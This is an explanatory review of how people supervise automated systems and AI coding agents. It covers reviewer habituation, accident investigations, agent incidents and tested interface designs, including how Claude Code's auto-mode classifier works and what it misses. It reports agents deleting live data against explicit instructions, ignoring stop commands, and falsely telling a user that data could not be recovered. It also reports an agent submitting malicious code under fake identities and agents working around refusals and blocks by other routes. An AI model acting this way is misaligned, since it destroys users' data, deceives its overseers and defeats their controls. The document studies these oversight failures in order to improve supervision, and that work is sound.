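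Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. After adjusting for factors such as the type and value of the task, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point expertise scale added about 9% more actions and 13% more text. An expert's sessions would therefore have roughly 40% more actions and 60% more text than a novice's. An expert who reads faster than a novice could still have a higher review load.

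Experts recovered better from visible trouble. Sessions that ran into errors or failed tests still ended in verified success 15% of the time for experts and 4% for novices. Part of this difference may be circular, because the model rated people as more expert if they corrected the agent and asked it to verify the right things.

### Reviewing an agent's code

Reviewers of finished code have more time than people answering prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone reviews before they are added. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Together, these people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The table compares reviews from the start and end of the reviewers' experience with agents.

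| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the other reviews, people commented without approving the code or asking for changes. The rise in approval is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when comparing the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's work. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

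The reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of the agents' pull requests and 38% of the human ones. By June, their approval of human pull requests had fallen to 29%, and they approved the agents' about ten percentage points more often. But this comparison is by month and does not follow the same reviewers across both kinds of work. The human pull requests may also have changed, for instance if developers started giving easier jobs to agents.

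Another possible explanation is that the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and reviewers should approve more often if the code is better. In an interview with Willison, Claude Code's product lead described a similar change in her own work. When the agent first came out, she read every prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused, but she delegated more with each new model. Willison reports that her team still reviews critical changes to Claude Code by hand.

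Yu and colleagues tested whether approval rose with a reviewer's experience or with the date. Experience predicted approval much better, which counts against a general improvement in agents as the explanation. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, and half of them had written about 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so reviewers were not simply approving smaller changes.

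Yu and colleagues' main evidence for habituation is the 22% drop in comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, which the researchers take as a sign that they were inspecting the code less. But reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers did not measure code quality and accept that they cannot rule this out. Comparing the number of faults later found in early and late approvals would be a better test.

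The typical time between a pull request's arrival and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This wait includes time in the queue, so the increase may reflect a growing backlog more than careful reading. Pressure to keep up with the volume of pull requests could therefore have contributed to the rise in approvals, alongside habituation and justified trust.

### What supervisors check instead

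In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, where people could choose several answers, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

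The interviewees gave different reasons for reviewing less carefully. One stopped caring because the requests were all similar. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, with three hours to deliver the work, read nothing and shipped the code once it passed a test. In these accounts, repetition, volume and deadlines all reduce scrutiny, but a log would record the same approval each time.

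Of those surveyed, 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider powers, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Selective reading would be a sensible way to use limited attention, but people may overestimate how reliably they do it. They also have to notice that a request is a deletion before they can decide to read it more carefully.

Even a refusal in the log does not prove that the supervisor kept control. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking for approval and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether this approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

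For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at one company. The developers put much of their effort into setting limits, agreeing on a plan and dividing the work into small tasks before the agent started. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long.

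Afterwards, developers often relied on the plan and the test results, or skimmed the agent's summary and the names of the functions it had written. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. Asking an agent to fix a fault gave developers more to read, because the agent might also change other parts of the code.

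A few developers read every line. One approved each line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Reading every line gives much less protection when the reviewer does not know what a mistake would look like.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it safer not to watch them work and easier to review the results. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and the same habits may work less well with agents that run for hours.

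*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) shows why a good plan and a finished result can be misleading. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents carry out ordinary research tasks. The team sets the tasks and conditions, runs the agents without watching them continuously, and examines their outputs and logs afterward. Some results that at first looked complete turned out to depend on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

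An agent can make errors like these while carrying out a plan that its supervisor was right to approve. The laboratory found them because its job was to evaluate agents, and it had repeatable tasks and scientists who knew which methods were acceptable. A developer reviewing a single run before a deadline may have only the result, a passing test and the agent's own summary.

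## Accident and incident investigations

An approval log rarely records what else was on the screen or what the supervisor knew at the time. After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct both, sometimes to a fraction of a second, and identify the step at which the supervisor failed.

### Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router sent millions of erroneous orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

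Knight's router split each incoming order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before the loss, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades, so the eighth server never registered that an order was complete and kept sending more of the smaller orders.

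Knight's staff received the first warning at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. An internal system sent a group of employees 97 automated e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not show limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

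The staff had noticed the problem but did not understand it, because the account also held positions from other sources. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Undoing the most recent change is a common first response to a software fault, and experienced engineers may be especially quick to try it.

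Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router would also have stopped genuine customer orders, so hesitation is understandable. But the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router kept running.

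Knight's router followed fixed rules, so its staff should have had an easier job than a coding agent's supervisor.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base, killing both airmen. The crew operated a Patriot battery, which tracks and shoots down missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming at them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

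They looked at the right display, noticed the track and acted in time, but they misunderstood what it was. Much of the information they needed was wrong or missing:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about.
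- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of aircraft around them.

British investigators described the Patriot crew as "fully trained", but its training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. More training of the same kind might only have made this crew quicker to fire. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

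The case is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. The crew followed wrong automated advice, but nothing on their display contradicted it, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. They might have used part of the minute to question the neighbouring battery, though an answer might not have come in time.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how the Patriot missile defense system performed in the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 4,500 as a missile, false targets would have been about as common as real ones. Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three airmen.

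The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control, but that alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators already had the final decision and lacked the information to make it well. The Board also called for better identification equipment and better information sharing between air defence systems.

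### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) combined the car's data with video of the operator in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

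| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 seconds | Leaves a bend and predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
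| About 1 second | Still holding off braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Gives up control in response to the steering | Starts to steer |

The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked her view, so the failure was at the first step, looking. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, or two seconds if the operator first saw the pedestrian on leaving the bend. Drivers in the take-over studies needed an average of 2.72 seconds, so with only two seconds even an attentive operator might not have avoided the collision, though braking late would still have reduced its force.

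Lack of training does not explain the failure. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, in a programme that used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. She had supervised the car on this route 73 times and received an award for her performance a few months earlier. During the trip, her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds.

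The NTSB called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible after 73 runs, but one person's behaviour can't establish it, since people also watch television in dull jobs without automation. Uber's disciplinary records offer some support, because supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators yet caught 18 of them breaking the rule against using phones in less than a year.

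Uber relied heavily on the operator. Its engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They expected the operator to handle a real emergency during that second, but the system did not alert her when one began. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them.

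Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

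### Recent incidents with AI agents

Information about accidents with AI agents comes mostly from users and news reports. It is much less complete than the evidence about the Uber crash, but it covers failures at different steps.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her e-mail and told it to confirm with her before acting. It started deleting messages without asking. In a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". The failure came in stopping the agent, after she had noticed the error, understood it and decided to intervene.

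According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when software shortens the record of a long session so the model can continue. The agent also ignored repeated commands to stop. Yue called her own part a "rookie mistake" because she had tested the agent on a small mailbox before giving it her much larger real one. The test gave Yue, an expert in AI safety, good reason to trust the agent with a small mailbox but not with a large one.

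In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). A freeze on changes was in force, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without approval, but it deleted the database without giving him a chance to refuse.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by returning to an earlier version. This was wrong, and he eventually recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known then what he learned later. A supervisor who relies on an agent to explain the damage can therefore make a second mistake. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

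The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left even less time for a supervisor to intervene. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the cloud provider carried out the agent's request without asking for confirmation and kept the backups in the same storage volume as the live data. The agent also had credentials that let it access the live environment from a test environment. The founder blamed these arrangements more than the AI model.

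These incidents support Jarmak's warning that an instruction does not remove an agent's ability to act. They provide little evidence about how well the users were paying attention. Lemkin and the PocketOS founder had no approval prompt to misread, and Yue was watching closely enough to see the problem.

### A malicious change that a reviewer refused

The maintainer of a real open-source project stopped an agent in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent submitted malicious code to the project and used fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to an Institute statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Institute knew of no harm outside the test.

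The Institute (AISI) discovered the submission separately. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related tests. By then the agent had submitted the code, so staff could only prevent further harm.

The maintainer had several advantages over the other supervisors. A proposed change to an open-source project does nothing until somebody accepts it, so the maintainer had no deadline. They had also not given the agent its task and were not waiting for the result. But the agent's false identities added social pressure, and a different maintainer might have given in. One refusal cannot show which of these circumstances mattered, or how often reviewers catch malicious code.

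### What cases cannot show

Investigators usually study errors that somebody missed, so their reports don't show what share of errors supervisors miss. Ten reports on ten missed errors would look the same whether supervisors had missed ten errors out of 20 or ten out of 1,000. The maintainer's refusal might never have become public if the agent had not belonged to a government institute.

The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode. In one, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. That takeover is on the list only because it ended in a collision. Uber asked operators to log every takeover on a tablet in the car, and such logs could give a better idea of how often supervision succeeds, but they would still leave out errors that nobody noticed and that did no harm.

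Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's 97 e-mails seem hard to miss once the loss is known, but the SEC does not report how many other automated messages the recipients got that morning. Claims about what caused an accident, or what would have prevented it, are uncertain too. Volvo's simulations of the Uber crash assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the Patriot failures happened.

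An investigator's job affects which causes get the most attention. The SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to have adequate controls, so it concentrated on Knight's controls rather than on individual employees' thinking. The NTSB put the Uber operator's inattention first and the company's failings second. British investigators listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the Patriot crew's training, but found that the crew had followed their rules. These differences do not prove that operators were more to blame in one case than in another.

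People involved in an accident may also have reasons to describe it in a particular way. The Uber operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no activity. The PocketOS founder, who wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as lifeof_jer, was criticising companies whose products he had paid for. The agents' own explanations are even weaker evidence. In both database deletions, the agent produced an apology or confession when the user questioned it, but a language model can write a convincing explanation without any reliable record of what caused its action. Lemkin's agent had also given him false information about recovering his data.

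Details can change as others repeat the story. Ahmed reported that an AI researcher, speaking at a technology conference the following month, said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent attempted to delete her e-mails.

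## Interface designs and working arrangements that have been tested

Accident investigators can't test whether the changes they recommend would have helped, but researchers can compare people doing the same task with and without a change. Each change usually addresses only one kind of failure, so a design that makes people look at a command does little for someone who wouldn't understand it.

### Handing the task back

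In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether people monitor automation better after doing its job themselves. Participants spent three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation, tracking a target and managing fuel while they monitored an automated engine task. In the first 40 minutes, every group caught few of the automation's failures. Everyone in one group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. A control group left the task automated throughout.

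Both groups that had a manual period caught significantly more failures afterwards. The manual period meant ten minutes of extra work in an hour and a half, and the second method didn't require it of people who were already monitoring well. But the experiment ran for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last a working day. It also doesn't show whether people improved because they had practised the task or because the change broke the monotony.

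*Implementing adaptive function allocation* reports that, in a similar simulation, shifting work between pilots and the machine improved monitoring even though the monitoring task stayed the same. It may also have made tracking less steady. Johnson's (2025) review of adaptive automation also cites laboratory work in which intermediate or adaptive automation produced better performance than either fully manual or fully automatic control.

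The exact timing of handovers seems to matter less. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured the brain activity of 40 students as they worked on several tasks. For half the students, a computer switched the tracking task between manual and automatic based on how engaged their brain signals suggested they were. Each of the other students received the same switches as a student in the first half, regardless of their own brain activity. The two groups performed about equally well. Matching the switches to students' own brain activity improved situation awareness only among those whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency.

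In a second experiment, participants could press a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. They managed the simulation's resources worse and reported a higher workload than people who had the same switches made for them. This suggests that a fixed schedule may work better than asking a busy supervisor to decide when to switch.

For a coding agent, the equivalent would be for a developer to regularly make some database changes by hand. The analogy is loose because the participants always took back the same small task, while an agent's work varies from day to day.

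### Exposing people to failures

Supervisors can also practise on staged failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 students diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though some complacency remained. The result fits the silent-defect experiment, where programmers repaired more defects after learning that some of their earlier solutions were wrong.

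Airports show baggage screeners simulated threats while they work, a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested the principle on laboratory volunteers. Several attempts to make the volunteers less reluctant to report rare targets failed, but a series of short retraining periods worked. During these periods, targets were common and the volunteers learned whether each answer was right. They then kept a better response criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

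A company could plant harmless test commands among an agent's approval prompts, much as Anthropic did once per session in its experiment with 1,053 testers. Suppose it adds three to the 300 prompts that a developer answers in an afternoon, when one real request in a thousand is dangerous. Dangerous-looking requests then become about 11 times as common. If the developer cares as much about missing a planted command as a real one, the earlier cost rule gives these results for a d′ of 2:

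| | No planted commands | Three planted commands |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 44% | 85% |
| Harmless requests refused in an afternoon | About 5 | About 50 |

The extra catches come entirely from greater caution, which is why false objections rise so much. Planted commands might also keep the developer from drifting into approving commands without reading them, which would improve detection with a smaller rise in false objections. The calculation omits this benefit because it assumes that the developer reads everything.

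### Prompts that are harder to ignore

People may stop noticing a warning because it always looks the same. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) tested whether changing its appearance helps. For three weeks, participants saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

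This is better evidence of habituation than a rising approval rate. If people had only been learning which requests were harmless, changing the warning's border or colour should have made no difference. But the participants were ordinary phone users who saw far fewer warnings than a developer using a coding agent does, and even a changing design may become familiar after several hundred prompts.

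Another approach forces people to attend to the most important part of a message. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared dialogs that only highlighted a field with dialogs that blocked the risky option until the person had attended to the field. In one experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times with nothing useful in the field before critical information appeared there. People who saw the blocking designs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw the ordinary dialog.

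That is a large effect, and the test closely resembles a delete command appearing among hundreds of routine ones. But if typing the name of the folder adds five seconds to each prompt, 300 prompts take an extra 25 minutes. A supervisor with two agents, whose review load was 0.75 in the earlier example, would reach a load of exactly one. The design is therefore practical only for a small share of requests, and it needs a way to select them. It also addresses only attention, so a developer who has typed a folder's name may still not know that it holds customer records.

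### Showing doubt and asking for a judgement first

Someone who reads an agent's advice carefully can still trust it too much. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a way to prevent this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots flew a simulator with an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the rest also saw its changing confidence in its current advice. Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

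This is some of the strongest evidence that an interface can help experts, because the pilots were experienced and flew better with the display. The display showed them when to doubt the aid, which an overall reliability figure cannot do. Such a display can only help if the system's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. A coding agent that reports the same confidence about test data and customer records would give its supervisor no such signal.

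Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They asked 199 people recruited online to make decisions about meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People using these designs accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who were shown the suggestion with an explanation.

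People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this tension between what users like and what keeps them critical. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could remove the feature that prevents errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so they may do least for the supervisors who most need them.

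A developer could write down a judgement before reading an agent's plan for a database change, but nobody could do so before each of 300 commands. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the supervisor's view first, partly so that it can be compared with the final decision. The record would be useful even if the supervisor gave in to wrong advice, as some doctors did in the mammogram experiment with misleading risk estimates.

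### Making an agent's record easier to check

Supervisors who are willing to think still have to find the error, often in a long record of the agent's actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to present that record, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

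The first study showed how much people missed with the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the correct answer.

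The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so some of the gap may come from errors that were easier to spot. But participants' explanations suggest that the design mattered too. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to those steps.

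The researchers then built a display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the full record. In the final study, 12 new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
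| Confidence after catching an error (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster but did not find more of them. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The four-point gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. Confidence rose most when people missed an error, so they ended up more confident when they had missed an error than when they had caught one.

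The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The time taken fell by 0.65 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 1.54 to an increase of 0.12. Confidence after a miss rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The results also do not rule out a useful improvement in accuracy.

The false confidence may have arisen because the checklist repeated the agent's own claims. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account of its work, so any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

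The part of the checklist that listed the agent's assumptions seems the most promising, because it revealed choices people might not have known the agent had made. Participants liked it, and some used it to find errors. But it added information about only one kind of mistake, and software would have to generate the list reliably before the list could help outside a study.

### Approving the plan and leaving time to undo

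A supervisor can avoid many small decisions by reviewing the agent's plan once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore a project but normally cannot edit it until the user approves a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can respond to the plan by letting the agent proceed under an automated check, choosing to approve each edit by hand, or sending the plan back for changes.

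The evidence on whether reviewing plans improves supervision is discouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a finding by He and colleagues that involving users in planning did not produce appropriate trust. Their own first study suggests why. The agent made important choices only after it ran into an obstacle, such as the missing price at the aquarium, so no plan could have shown them. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw partial results.

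Delayed execution and undo give supervisors more time. No experiment is needed to show that a longer deadline is easier to meet, since this follows from the earlier deadline calculation. If the cloud provider keeps deleted data for a day, a developer who was seconds too late to stop a deletion has almost 24 hours to reverse it. The founder of PocketOS knew that the data was gone, so he could have used those hours.

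Undo helps much less with silent defects, because the time limit for undoing may pass before anybody notices one. It also takes up storage, and it cannot take back an e-mail that someone has read or a password that has leaked. People might even review less carefully if they expect to be able to reverse a mistake, but it would take an experiment to find out whether they do, and by how much.

Claude Code decides which actions need review based on whether they can be reversed. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a separate review, partly because developers can inspect those edits through version control, which records each change.

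### Letting a program review most actions

In Turan's model of a reviewer who gets tired, review worked best when a program handled some requests and passed the rest to a person. Claude Code's auto mode goes further and passes very few requests to a person. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by November 2026 auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

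Each action goes through a fixed sequence, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

1. The software first applies any rules the user has set. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. Most actions that only read information, and most edits inside the working folder, go ahead.
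3. A separate AI model, called the classifier, reviews nearly everything else and allows or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the user gets approval prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In a run with no one available to answer, the blocked action does not go ahead, but the agent continues working.

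The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Human supervisors rarely have this protection, since they usually read the agent's summary first. The omission also means that the classifier may not be able to determine whether a name in a command came from a reliable source or from the agent's guess.

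The review starts with a quick step that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower step that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unwanted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
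| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

Under the assumptions of the earlier calculations, the first step has a d′ of about 2.9, and the two steps together have a d′ of about 3.6. The second step therefore makes the check better at separating good actions from bad ones, as well as more lenient. The 17% represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Reading more of the conversation does not settle such a case, because the user may never have said what they would accept.

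In an independent test, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that the check let through 81% of risky actions in deliberately ambiguous cases, far above Anthropic's figure of 17%. They attribute the difference to the kind of work they tested. Anthropic has since added many rules to the check. The two figures suggest that the check's performance depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do. Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already warned that the feature might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

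Anthropic also used deliberate attacks to improve the check. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work at Anthropic's request. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the check, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the testing used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the check to known attacks. However, both this result and the 89% block rate for dangerous commands in the experiment with testers were measured on attacks or commands that somebody chose.

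Filtering could make a person's remaining decisions easier. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the check blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones. About one in six blocked actions would be dangerous. A person who reviewed only blocked actions would therefore see danger far more often, which should counteract the prevalence effect. But they would never see the 17% of dangerous actions that the check allowed. In practice they would also see few of the blocked actions, because the agent usually finds another route without asking.

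Users can set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish anything before they have reviewed it, and the classifier blocks actions that break them. According to Anthropic's documentation, context compaction can remove such a limit. Yue said this happened to her own instruction. Compaction does not remove a rule in the settings that forbids the action.

Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. Its engineers write that the automated check is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" there. The advice assumes that people review a few important changes more carefully than hundreds of routine ones, which the experiment with testers did not examine. Someone who switches to manual approval for an important change but reviews it no more carefully than a routine one may be less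 safe than with the automated check.

Some experienced users have adopted the advice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer who verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands outright. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these examples show that the arrangement is workable, but not how many errors it catches.

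Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This saves users a great deal of time and removes many prompts that people were probably approving without reading. But when a prompt does appear, the user may have been away from the work for much longer. The simulator experiments suggest that they will then need time to find out what the agent has been doing before they can judge the request.

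### Proposals without a direct test

Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research to recommend many other ways to support supervisors, but do not test them. Several concern working conditions: enforced breaks, shifts, moving people between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. Others would give the review to someone who does not benefit from approving the result, and stop rewarding people for sheer output.

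Of these ideas, breaks have the strongest support from earlier experiments, since people in Mackworth's clock test recovered completely after half an hour's rest. That test involved a very dull task, so a break may do less for a developer who approves commands out of habit. Skill practice plausibly helps too, but this is less certain because the evidence from the Boeing 747 pilots was mixed.

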